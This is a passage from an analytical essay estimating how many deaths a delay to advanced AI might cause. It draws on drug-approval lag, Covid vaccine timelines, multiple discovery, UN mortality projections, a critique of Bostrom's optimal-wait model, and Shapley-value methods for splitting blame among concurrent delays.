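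A bigger problem is that most of the years Philipson wants to save are spent testing whether drugs work. The multiple of 15 should apply to drugs that have been shown to work. About four in ten drugs that enter a Phase III trial fail it, and getting an ineffective drug sooner does not help patients. Philipson proposes to replace some of the lost evidence by comparing patients with people outside the trial and by collecting more data after a drug is on sale. His estimate depends more on whether these methods would identify the drugs that fail than on the number of years saved.

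The estimate for a speed-up that actually happened is much smaller. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review their drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* values the result at $5 to $19 billion for consumers and $11 to $13 billion for producers. Philipson's figure for one year is 300 to 600 times the combined total. The two figures measure different things, because the fees shortened only the final review and affected fewer products, but a gap that wide is still a reason not to rely on the larger one.

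### Hepatitis C and the next drug in line

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Until 2013 most treatments required months of interferon injections, which made patients ill and often failed. Newer pills, taken in the right combination, cure more than nine patients in ten. The first major one was sofosbuvir, which Gilead sells as Sovaldi.

| FDA approval | Drug | Company | Strains of the virus | Contains sofosbuvir |
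|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2013 | Sovaldi | Gilead | 1 to 4 | Yes |
| 10 October 2014 | Harvoni | Gilead | 1 | Yes |
| 19 December 2014 | Viekira Pak | AbbVie | 1 | No |
| 28 January 2016 | Zepatier | Merck | 1 and 4 | No |
| 28 June 2016 | Epclusa | Gilead | 1 to 6 | Yes |
| 3 August 2017 | Mavyret | AbbVie | 1 to 6 | No |

Suppose the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir had arrived ten years late and rival drugs had arrived when they did. Americans with strain 1 of the virus, about three quarters of patients, would have waited 54 weeks for Viekira Pak. Those with strains 2 and 3, most of the rest, would have waited three years and eight months for Mavyret. The average wait would have been about 1.7 years, or 17% of the ten-year delay. If the drugs prevented 10,000 deaths a year once widely used, the delay would have caused about 17,000 deaths, compared with the 100,000 given by multiplying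 by the full ten years.

Even 54 weeks slightly overstates the delay, because patients with strain 1 still had to take interferon with Sovaldi. Their first approved interferon-free treatment was arguably Harvoni, and Viekira Pak followed only ten weeks later.

Without sofosbuvir, however, the rivals might not have released their drugs when they did. Gilead agreed in 2011 to pay $11 billion for the company that invented it, a sign to other companies that the market was valuable. Without that sign, AbbVie might have moved more slowly, or it might have moved faster for a chance to be first. AbbVie would also have had no serious competitor for over a year. Gilead charged $84,000 for a course of Sovaldi, its brand of sofosbuvir, and many insurers paid only for the sickest patients until competition brought prices down.

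The delay would have been worse in Egypt, where the campaign to treat everybody relied on cheap local copies of sofosbuvir. An expensive American alternative would have helped little, and a cheap copy of it might have taken years longer to arrive.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Larry Ellison has described a cancer vaccine that could be devised in 48 hours, and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was designed about that quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's design two days later.

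| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| The large trial and FDA authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, less than 1% of the total time. A faster design could have saved two days at most, but one that took two months would have delayed every later stage by about two months. Before those two days, scientists had spent years learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, and they had learned from work on MERS, a related virus, how to hold the key protein in the right shape.

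The trials were quick for reasons that would not apply to most diseases. The virus was spreading so fast that Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people soon had the 196 Covid cases it used for its main analysis. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that Covid vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in the year from 8 December 2020, based on officially reported Covid deaths, or 19.8 million based on all deaths above the normal level. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020–2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates only 2.5 million for the whole period from 2020 to 2024. Much of the difference comes from what the papers assume would have happened to unvaccinated people. The Watson paper also assumes that nothing else would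 have changed without vaccines, but governments might well have kept lockdowns longer.

The number of deaths from a one-month delay in COVID-19 vaccination would have depended on when the delay came, because the waves of infection would not have been delayed too. A delay just before the deadly Delta wave in the spring of 2021 would have left fewer people protected when it hit, while a delay before a quiet period would have caused far fewer deaths. Dividing the estimated 19.8 million deaths that vaccines prevented in their first year by 12 gives 1.65 million per month of delay, but that figure would be right only if the delay had simply shifted the benefits by a month.

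According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the University of Chicago economist Mulligan estimated that half a year's delay from the approval process cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA had speeded the process up.

Rival products would have reduced the harm from a delay to Moderna's vaccine less than they did for hepatitis C drugs. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a week before Moderna's, so if Moderna's alone had come six months late, Americans would still have had a vaccine in December. But doses were scarce, and without Moderna's, millions of people would have waited weeks or months longer for an injection. A rival product limits the delay for all patients only if its makers can supply all of them.

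### Discoveries made twice

Scientists also have rivals who may make the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, described 264 such cases he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four to nine in the rest.

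Merton went further and argued that nearly every discovery would have had a second discoverer. Many discoveries seem to have had only one discoverer because the others gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them. If he is right, any single scientist's absence usually makes little difference to the world.

The effect of losing one discoverer depends on how long the second would have taken. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton notes that in Merton's cases of multiple discovery, only about a fifth of the discoveries came within a year of each other, while about a third were ten or more years apart. Patients with a fatal disease would not live to benefit from a second discovery ten years later.

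A list of repeated discoveries also can't be used on its own to count the discoveries that nobody repeated. *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (Simonton, 1979) uses a larger collection of 579 cases, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 26 had more. Those numbers are close to what chance would produce if discoveries that were ready to be made had an average of 0.7 discoverers each. Half of them would then have had no discoverer at the time, 35% would have had one, and 15% would have had two or more. So about two thirds of the discoveries that were made would have had a single discoverer. The chance model is crude, but it fits the same kind of evidence as Merton's and leads to nearly the opposite conclusion.

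The lists can also mislead because they often treat similar inventions as the same one. Two cures for one disease, such as Viekira Pak and Sovaldi, may suit different patients. The lists can hide long delays too. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until several botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Someone compiling a list could count the 1900 results as a good example of simultaneous discovery, although most biologists had gone without the idea for 34 years.

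Why people make the same discovery at the same time is the more important question for a delay to AI. At least four astronomers independently saw sunspots in 1610 and 1611 because they had all just got telescopes. Astronomers would have found sunspots at about the same date without any one of the four, but if the telescope had arrived ten years later, all four would have been delayed.

### What carries over to advanced AI

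Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could not study it properly in the laboratory until 1999, when Ralf Bartenschlager's group in Germany got part of it to copy itself inside human liver cells. Rival companies then used such cells to find and test their drugs. If that method had come three years later, both Sovaldi and Viekira Pak would probably have been delayed, and patients could not have used one while waiting for the other.

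Advanced AI would be a tool of this kind, so the 54-week gap between the two drugs would be a poor guide to the effects of delaying it. A delay to AI would hold back every treatment that depended on it. Researchers could keep using existing tools in the meantime, but none of these cases shows how much that would shorten the delay to treatments when the missing technology is meant to speed up nearly all of biology at once.

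The Covid timetable applies to cures that nobody can test until AI has designed them, but a dementia drug trial would take longer than a few months to record enough cases.

The death counts from the drug lag are the least useful evidence for estimating deaths from an AI delay. Wardell could count deaths from nitrazepam's late approval because British doctors were already prescribing it. If the whole world delayed AI, no country would have the missing drugs for comparison, and nobody would know what those drugs were. Anyone who tried to list them could also overlook their main benefits, because doctors may take years to learn what a new drug is best for, as they did with beta blockers.

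Delaying one company would delay advanced AI less than delaying all of them, because several companies are building it with similar methods and chips. If the leader stopped for five years and a rival was six months behind, advanced AI would arrive six months late. Even if that delayed every cure by six months, it would cause 28 million deaths, compared with 280 million if every company stopped for five years.

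## Whether each further year of delay costs fewer lives

Most of the estimates so far use the same number of deaths for every year of delay, so a ten-year delay is counted as causing ten times as many deaths as a one-year delay. Later years might add fewer deaths, because medicine would have had more time to catch up without AI. They might also add more, because the world's population is ageing and the number of people who die each year is rising.

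A marginal year is one further year of delay on top of those already incurred. The deaths it causes are

deaths from year n = (S(n) − S(n − 1)) × D(n).

S(n) is the shift after n years of delay, so the bracket is the shift that year n adds. D(n) is the number of deaths per year that the cure would prevent at the arrival date that results from n years of delay.

In the earlier example, a disease kills a million people a year, and AI would cure it in 2036 and a gene therapy in 2039. Each of the first three years of delay postpones the cure by a year, so each causes a million deaths. Later years of delay cause no more, because patients have the gene therapy by then. If the disease were becoming 5% more common every year, the first three years of delay would cause 1 million, 1.05 million and 1.1 million deaths.

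### When nobody knows the date of the other cure

For a real disease, the gene therapy might come in 2039, in 2060 or never. Each year of delay makes patients wait another year only if no other cure has arrived by then. On average, it therefore adds a fraction of a year equal to the chance that no other cure has arrived. The average total wait added is the sum of those chances over all the years of delay.

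Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that researchers find the cure without advanced AI, and that AI's cure is ten years off if nobody delays it. The chance that no other cure comes in those ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Even the first year of delay therefore adds only about 0.8 years, because in nearly one case in five patients would have the cure already. Counting the chance continuously within each year, the expected shift after N years of delay is

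S(N) = 0.98¹⁰ × (1 − 0.98ᴺ) / 0.0202,

where 0.0202 is −ln 0.98.

| Year of delay | Further shift from that year (years) | Total shift so far (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 25.7 |

Each further year of delay postpones the cure by 2% less than the year before. Ten years of delay would postpone it by 7.4 years on average, and fifty years would postpone it by 26. A permanent ban would postpone it by 40 years, because ordinary research would eventually find it.

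For a short delay, most of the discount comes from the ten years before AI's cure was due rather than from the delay itself. If the cure were ready now, a ten-year delay would add 9.1 years instead of 7.4. If it were thirty years off, the same delay would add only 4.9. People who expect AI's cures later should therefore think that a year of delay would cause fewer deaths, even if they agree with everyone else about how good the cures will be.

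The 2% is only an illustration, and the chance might change from year to year. It could rise as researchers learn more about the disease, and the harm from each further year of delay would then fall faster than in the table. The difficulty of curing the disease could also be unknown. Suppose it is equally likely that the yearly chance is 4% and that people can't find the cure at all without AI. The average chance still starts at 2%, and the first year of delay adds 0.83 years, much as before. But each year without a cure makes it more likely that people can't find one without AI, so the fiftieth year of delay adds 0.54 years, compared with 0.30 in the table. For a very long ban, the chance that researchers can't cure a disease without AI matters more than how quickly they would cure the others.

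The declining figures also apply only to someone who decides on the whole delay in advance, not to a government that postpones AI one year at a time. If no other cure has turned up after 20 years and AI's is still ten years away, the next year of delay adds 0.81 years, exactly as the first one did. The figure for the twentieth year was lower at the start only because there was a fair chance that another cure would have been found by then.

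Bostrom fears that a pause could become permanent, and repeated postponement is one way this could happen. He compares it to a swimmer who resolves to go in, balks at the cold water, and balks again a minute later. It could happen even if nobody acts inconsistently. If the people in charge are always too young and healthy to mind waiting a few decades, then after those decades new people will be in charge, with their own reasons for waiting. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep putting the date off.

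### Many diseases at once

The earlier model, in which AI takes over the research where people left off, gives a different pattern for a single disease. Each year of delay causes the same number of additional deaths until ordinary research would have produced the cure, and later years cause none. If a cure needs 30 years of ordinary research from 2026, and an AI that works ten times as fast is due in 2036, each of the first 20 years of delay postpones the cure by 0.9 years. Further delay doesn't postpone it, because researchers finish the work in 2056 without AI.

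Researchers would cure different diseases at different dates, though. Suppose five diseases kill equal numbers of people and would take 5, 20, 30, 60 and 165 years of ordinary research to cure, counting from 2026. Researchers cure the first before AI arrives, so delaying AI doesn't change how many people it kills. As the delay grows, they cure the others one at a time, and further delay causes no more deaths from a disease once it is cured.

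| Years of delay | Diseases still waiting for AI | Average further shift from each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.72 |
| 11 to 20 | 3 of 5 | 0.54 |
| 21 to 50 | 2 of 5 | 0.36 |
| 51 to 155 | 1 of 5 | 0.18 |
| 156 onwards | none | 0 |

Ten years of delay postpones the cures by 7.2 years on average, and fifty years postpones them by 23.4. Those totals are close to the 7.4 and 26 above, partly by luck, since the five dates are invented. With hundreds of diseases, the steps would be too small to see and the average would fall gradually, much as it does for one disease with an uncertain date.

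The two models are similar. In this one, where k is the speed-up from AI, the average further shift is (1 − 1/k) times the share of deaths that come from diseases ordinary research would not yet have cured. In the other, it is the chance that ordinary research would not yet have cured a given disease. Someone who thinks that AI would build on earlier work, and is also unsure of the dates, can multiply that chance by (1 − 1/k). If k is 10, the first year of delay in the 2% example would then add 0.73 years instead of 0.81.

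The shares must be of deaths, not diseases. If researchers cured a hundred rare diseases during a delay but made no progress on heart disease, another year of delay would cause nearly as many deaths as before.

### More people will die each year

Between 1950 and 1990, the number of people who died each year barely changed, although the population more than doubled. StatisticsTimes, which lists the United Nations' yearly estimates, gives 48.5 million deaths in 1950 and 49.8 million in 1990. Better medicine and a young population offset the population growth. The number of deaths is no longer steady, and the UN expects it to rise every year for the rest of the century.

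| Year | Deaths (millions) | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 63.6 | 7.7 |
| 2036 | 74.9 | 8.4 |
| 2050 | 91.9 | 9.5 |
| 2080 | 116.9 | 11.4 |
| 2100 | 122.9 | 12.1 |

Most of the projected rise in yearly deaths comes from population ageing. If the death rate stayed at its 2024 level, population growth alone would raise yearly deaths from 62 million to about 74 million in 2050. The larger share of old people adds another 18 million, for a total of about 92 million. The Pew Research Center projects that the world's median age will rise from 31 today to 42 in 2100.

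The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. Deaths will still rise because the very large generations born in the second half of the last century are now reaching the ages at which people usually die. A treatment for ageing would therefore save more people in 2050 than in 2036, and a year's delay would cause more deaths then.

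The next table shows this multiplied by the shift from the 2% example. All of AI's cures count as one treatment, due at the start of 2036, that would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400.

| Year of delay | Calendar year | Yearly deaths the cures would prevent (millions) | Further shift (years) | Deaths caused by that year of delay (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2036 | 68.6 | 0.809 | 55 |
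| 10 | 2045 | 79.4 | 0.674 | 54 |
| 20 | 2055 | 90.3 | 0.551 | 50 |
| 30 | 2065 | 99.1 | 0.450 | 45 |
| 50 | 2085 | 111.6 | 0.301 | 34 |

The tenth year of delay causes almost as many deaths as the first, because ageing nearly offsets the growing chance of another cure for about a decade. After that, each further year causes clearly fewer deaths. In this example, a ten-year delay causes about 550 million deaths, close to the 560 million from the much cruder method of multiplying 56 million by ten. A fifty-year delay causes about 2.3 billion, compared with 2.8 billion by multiplication.

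In general, each further year of delay causes fewer deaths than the last only if the yearly chance of another cure exceeds the yearly growth in deaths. Deaths will grow by about 1.5% a year in the decade after 2036 and about 0.7% a year between 2055 and 2085. If the chance of another cure is 1% a year, each further year of delay would cause more deaths than the last for roughly the first two decades.

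The UN's projection already assumes that medicine will keep improving at roughly its usual pace. The 2% therefore has to be the chance of a breakthrough beyond that, or the calculation would count the same progress twice.

### Counting only people alive today

The totals above include people who have not been born yet. Counting only the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 requires a different curve. That group shrinks with every death, so its yearly deaths can't keep rising forever.

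Yearly deaths among people alive today will rise for a long time before they fall. Anyone in this group still alive in 2100 will be at least 74. Pew expects about 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over that year, so at most that many of today's people will still be alive. At least 5.9 billion of today's people must therefore die in the 75 years from 2026 to 2100, an average of at least 79 million a year. About 64 million people will die in 2026, so the yearly number has to climb well above today's level.

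The real average is probably higher. Campbell calculates in *Who Survives to 2098?* that about 15% of Americans now living will still be alive in 75 years. If the same share holds for the world, 7.1 billion of today's people will die in that time, or 94 million a year. The rest of the world is younger than the United States, which would raise the share who survive, but people in many countries die earlier, which would lower it.

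Yearly deaths among people alive in 2026 will probably peak around 2080, when many of those born around the turn of the century will be about 80, and then fall as fewer of them remain. By 2126 any survivors would be over 100. If advanced AI came later than that, a further year of delay would cause almost no deaths, counting only this group, whether or not anyone had found another cure.

Calculating the whole curve requires the cohort-component method, which Our World in Data uses in its population projection tool. The method starts with the number of people of each age and sex, subtracts those who die during the year, makes the rest a year older and repeats. To follow only people alive today, one leaves out births.

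Leaving out people not yet born makes little difference to the number of deaths each further year of delay adds, even after a few decades, because few of them would have died by then except as young children.

### Bostrom's constant risk

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and his model of waiting keeps everyone's yearly risk of death before launch at 2.5%, however long the wait lasts. Yearly deaths in the model therefore start at just over 200 million and fall as fewer people are left. Actual yearly deaths among people alive today start at about 62 million and rise.

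The yearly risk of 1 in 40 comes from an average remaining life of 40 years. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 "for simplicity". If the yearly risk of death never changes, the average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk, so an average of 40 years implies a risk of 1 in 40. But most people have a very small chance of dying this year and a large one when they are 85. Although the average is reasonable, the model therefore puts far too many of the deaths in the early years.

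The model is much closer to Campbell's figures for the United States over long periods. After 75 years, 15% of people are still alive in both.

What he gains from the simplification is a problem he can solve in a few lines. His Appendix A gives the expected remaining years of life if AI is launched after t years as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁.

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the share who survive to the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years they can then expect. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks before and after launch, and p is the chance of catastrophe, which safety work shrinks at the rate r. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the earlier formula for the best wait, which tells people to wait until p has fallen to

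(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

and then launch. A higher death rate raises this threshold, so it makes people accept a more dangerous launch. The m₀ in the denominator does the work of the but-for test, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

If the launch is certain to go well, the initial slope shows how much expected life a short delay removes. At an annual death rate (m₀) of 1 in 40, a one-year delay shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 years. At today's actual rate, about 1 in 130, the loss is about ten years.

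The next table starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe and compares the two rates. Yearly progress is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Yearly safety progress | Best wait at 1 in 40 | Risk at launch | Best wait at 1 in 130 | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 24 years | 39% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 28 years | 12% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 20 years | 6% |
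| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 5.6 years | 1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 2.2 years | 0.3% |

The longest waits come when progress is fairly slow, both with Bostrom's death rate and with the real one. Very fast progress soon removes the risk, and when progress is very slow, waiting achieves less. This is one of Bostrom's main findings. But correcting the death rate changes the advice at 5% progress. With his rate, people should accept roughly a one in three chance that everyone dies, and with the real one they should wait until the chance is closer to one in eight.

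The best wait at 5% progress falls from 28 years to roughly 20 after accounting for the ageing of today's population during such a long wait. That is still more than twice the best wait at Bostrom's rate.

The correction also matters less in his more elaborate versions. If people discount later years by 3% a year and life after launch is twice as good, the correction lengthens the wait at 5% progress from about 6 years to 13. In that case, part of the reason to launch sooner is impatience for the better life rather than the death rate.

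The model overstates the deaths caused by short delays threefold. This overstatement shrinks as the delay gets longer, and for very long delays the model understates the deaths that each further year adds. For 2100, it gives 32 million deaths among people alive today. The UN projects 123 million deaths in total that year, probably more than half of them among people over 80, all of whom have already been born. Nearly all the policies that people are seriously discussing involve short delays, where the model's error favours launching early.

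In his working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, he writes only that this becomes "plausible", which is the better word given the death rate he uses.

### A flat 0.7% a year

Others who weigh a delay against the risk of extinction use the actual death rate, which they put at about 0.7% of the population per year. Their break-even is therefore close to the 0.75 points of risk per year in the napkin calculation. The UN's figure for 2026 is 0.77%, so 0.7% is slightly low, but it is far more accurate than 2.5% for a delay that starts soon. The 0.7% figure becomes less accurate over time because it stays fixed while the population ages.

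The table shows total deaths over a wait that starts in 2026, as a share of the people alive at the start.

| Length of the wait | At a flat 0.7% a year | UN projection, including people not yet born | Bostrom's constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 7% | 8% | 22% |
| 30 years | 21% | 29% | 53% |
| 50 years | 35% | 55% | 71% |
| 75 years | 53% | 91% | 85% |

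If the UN column counted only people alive today, its figures would be a little lower at first and perhaps 85% of those shown by the end. The flat rate is good enough for a delay of ten years but much too low for one of fifty.

Some people who use the 0.7% figure think most of the public would accept only a much lower extinction risk to avoid a year's delay, because most people mind the death of a child much more than the death of someone who has had a long life. A rough adjustment for this takes the yearly risk of death for Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and halves it to give children extra weight, which gives about 0.1%.

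The weight given to deaths after 80 also affects whether each further year of delay does less harm than the last. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to be at age 80 or over, compared with 17% in 1995. Over that period, annual deaths before 80 would rise from about 43 million to no more than about 50 million, while deaths after 80 would rise from 9 million to over 50 million. Someone who gives little weight to deaths after 80 should therefore expect each further year of delay to do less harm as the chance of another cure grows, because the deaths they care about hardly increase. Someone who thinks an 85-year-old restored to youth would have as much to live for as anyone else has to count the whole increase.

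## Several causes of one delay: double counting and responsibility

Governments might pause AI in the same years that a shortage of chips or electricity would have held it back anyway. Most estimates so far assume that one policy causes the whole delay. When several things slow AI at once, adding up the deaths from each can count the same deaths two or three times.

Many things could slow AI. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, large data centres can wait years for a grid connection, and some local governments restrict where companies may build them. Bostrom points out that limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI too, although politicians mostly debate them for other reasons. Companies may also hold themselves back. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* lists the heads of Anthropic,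 OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters of a slowdown, though they disagree on how to achieve one.

Suppose any one of three such brakes would delay AI by a year, and cures are delayed by as long as AI is. Three studies, each examining a different brake, could then each attribute 56 million deaths to it, for a total of 168 million. If the brakes operate one after another, AI comes three years late and the total is right. If they all operate in the same year, AI comes one year late and the total is 112 million too high.

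### The critical path

Builders often deal with this problem. A building project has many steps, some of which can go on side by side, and the critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. Any other step has some spare time, called float, and can run late by that much without delaying the building.

The same method works for AI. Suppose a developer needs a data centre with a power supply, enough chips, and a good training method, and works on all three at once. The data centre takes 36 months, the chips 24 and the training method 30. Training then takes another six months, so advanced AI arrives after 42 months. The data centre is on the critical path, while the chips could be up to 12 months late, and the training method up to six, without delaying advanced AI.

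| What goes wrong | Data centre ready (month) | Chips ready | Method ready | AI arrives | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 24 | 30 | 42 | 0 |
| A 10-month pause in research on the method | 36 | 24 | 40 | 46 | 4 |
| The grid connection is 12 months late | 48 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 12 |
| Both of these | 48 | 24 | 40 | 54 | 12 |
| The grid connection is 12 months late, then a 10-month pause in training | 48 | 24 | 30 | 64 | 22 |

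On its own, the ten-month pause in research delays AI by only four months, because the research had six months to spare. The pause therefore causes about 19 million deaths, while a full ten-month delay would cause about 47 million. If the grid connection is a year late, the same pause causes no deaths, since the researchers would have finished early and waited for electricity. Training comes after everything else, so a ten-month pause in training delays AI by the full ten months.

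This counts somewhat against Bostrom's advice to pause late. A pause just before release delays it by the full length of the pause, while an early pause in research may overlap with other delays and so postpone release by much less. Bostrom could reply that a late pause also does far more for safety, and that nobody knows in advance how much an early one would overlap with other delays. Both replies are fair, but a government that wanted a pause to delay release as little as possible should look for a period when developers are already waiting for something else.

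Lawyers call a delay concurrent when either of two causes would have produced it alone. For example, the owner of a building might hand over the drawings a month late, while the contractor has no workers that same month. Each can truthfully say that the building would have been late anyway. English courts have mostly followed the approach in *Henry Boot v Malmaison* (1999), which gives the contractor an extra month, so he pays no damages for the delay. He usually can't recover his own costs for that month, because he would have had them anyway. In *City Inn v Shepherd* (2010), a Scottish court preferred to divide the delay between the two sides as seemed fair.

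The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) adds that true concurrency is rare. Usually one delay is already under way when the other begins. By that reasoning, a chip shortage that runs from 2030 to 2033 causes the whole delay, and a pause from 2031 to 2032 adds nothing. If the pause lasts until 2034, it adds one year.

These rules determine who pays under a contract. They are less useful for deciding who is responsible for deaths, because no contract assigns the risk of late AI.

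### A pause and a shortage in the same two years

Suppose a pause and a chip shortage each hold AI back for the same two years. AI comes two years late, and 112 million people die as a result.

| Method | Years due to the pause | Years due to the shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure each as if the other didn't exist | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Apply the but-for test to each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

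Only the last row adds up to the 112 million deaths from the actual two-year delay. The first row counts those deaths twice. The second attributes them to neither cause, because AI would still have been two years late if only the pause or only the shortage had occurred.

The Shapley value comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of people gain by working together. It adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result when it joins, and averages over every possible order. If the pause comes first, it adds two years and the shortage adds none. If the shortage comes first, the numbers are the other way round. The average is one year each. For two causes A and B, the share of A is

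½ × (effect of A alone) + ½ × (effect of both − effect of B alone).

The method's main attraction is that the shares always add up to the whole effect. It also works for brakes of different lengths. Suppose a five-year pause and a three-year shortage start together, and AI comes five years late. In effect, the method splits each year equally among the brakes operating in it. The pause gets half of the first three years and all of the last two, or 3.5 years, and the shortage gets the other 1.5. The but-for test gives the pause two years and the shortage none, which leaves three of the five years unassigned.

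### Sixty million deaths and two obstacles

Now suppose that AI finding the cures and regulators approving them quickly would together prevent 60 million deaths, but that neither alone would save anyone.

| Deaths (millions) | Approval stays slow | Approval becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes late | 60 | 60 |
| AI comes on time | 60 | 0 |

Someone can attribute all 60 million deaths to late AI by assuming that approval will be fast, or to slow approval by assuming that AI will come on time. Both calculations are correct, but adding them gives 120 million deaths, twice as many as could occur. If AI is late and approval is slow, neither is a cause under the but-for test, again because removing one obstacle would leave the other to cause the same deaths. The Shapley value attributes 30 million deaths to each obstacle.

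The arithmetic for two obstacles to a cure is the same as for the pause and the shortage, since either obstacle alone is enough to do all the damage. But people are more likely to make the opposite mistake. When two things slow AI, each side says that the delay would have happened anyway, whereas campaigners against each obstacle to a cure tend to assume that the other will go away.

Anyone deciding whether to delay AI should therefore consider how likely fast approval is. If the chance is 30%, and the delay doesn't change it, delaying AI causes 18 million expected deaths. A campaigner for faster approval should do the same calculation using the chance that AI arrives on time. Each result is the right number for that person's decision, but the two shouldn't be added together because they can count some of the same people.

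### The 30.7 million cancer deaths

In the Washington Examiner's *China is racing to cure cancer. America can’t afford to lose* (2026), Saul Anuzis argues that the FDA spends too long checking whether drugs work. He is president of the 60 Plus Association, which campaigns for older people. After describing how a slow approval can lead to a cancer patient's death, he writes that an estimated 30.7 million Americans will die of cancer between 2030 and 2064. A hurried reader could easily think the FDA will have caused all those deaths, though Anuzis doesn't quite say so.

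The number comes from *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, which addresses a different question: what the United States would gain if nobody died of cancer from 2030 onwards. The 30.7 million is every cancer death that the country would otherwise have in those 35 years. Those people would have lived another 380 million years in total, or about 12 each. The paper values this at $197 trillion. ITIF's *Eliminating Cancer Deaths Generate 186 Trillion Total Economic Benefits* (2026) reports on a version by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson that has the same number of deaths but a value of $186 trillion.

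Slow approval would be to blame for all 30.7 million deaths only if a cure for every cancer were ready by 2030 and the FDA then held it back for 35 years. Delaying such a cure by one year would cause about 880,000 deaths (30.7 million divided by 35). The cure doesn't exist, so the real number for a one-year delay is much smaller.

Different campaigns can count the same deaths. The 56 million deaths for each year AI is delayed include nearly every American who would have died of cancer that year. Campaigners for larger research budgets, earlier screening or a ban on cigarettes could each count a large part of the 30.7 million as well. The dollar estimates overlap too. Anuzis also quotes Philipson's estimate that approving drugs a year sooner would be worth about $10 trillion. According to Unleash Prosperity, Philipson built this FDA estimate by extending his work on cancer. Some of the value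 comes from cancer drugs, so adding it to the $186 trillion would count some cures twice.

Counting only deaths that an existing drug could have prevented gives a much smaller number. Think Global Health's *The Economics of Lung Cancer and Drug Delays in Latin America* reports that between 2006 and 2021, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico approved drugs about two years after the FDA, and Colombia three years after. Without delays in access, the five countries could have avoided 8,694 deaths, about one for every 3,500 of the American deaths. The countries and periods differ, but the narrower count is the main reason for the gap.

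### Fractions that add up to more than one

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without some exposure, such as smoking. Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) explain in *Why Population Attributable Fractions Can Sum to More Than One* that the fractions for different causes often add up to more than 100%, and that this needn't be an error.

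Suppose that 100 people die of lung disease. Fifty died only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos, 30 died from smoking alone, 10 from asbestos alone, and 10 for other reasons. Without smoking, 80 of the 100 would have lived, and without asbestos, 60 would have. These shares add up to 140%, although removing both causes would have saved only 90 people. Fifty people are counted twice, because removing either cause would have saved them.

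This can also happen with AI when one delay follows another. Suppose a cure was due at the start of 2036 and would reach everyone at once. A two-year pause and then a separate two-year chip shortage put it off until 2040. A woman with the disease dies in 2039. With only one of the delays, the cure would have come in 2038 and she would have lived, so under the but-for test both the pause and the shortage caused her death. A man who dies of the disease in 2037 would have died even with only one of the delays, so the test finds that neither caused his death.

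In this example, the but-for test attributes the deaths of 2038 and 2039 to both delays and those of 2036 and 2037 to neither. It assigns 112 million deaths to each delay, for a total of 224 million. That total is correct for a four-year delay, but it counts half of the people twice and leaves out the other half, so a correct total doesn't prove that the right people were counted.

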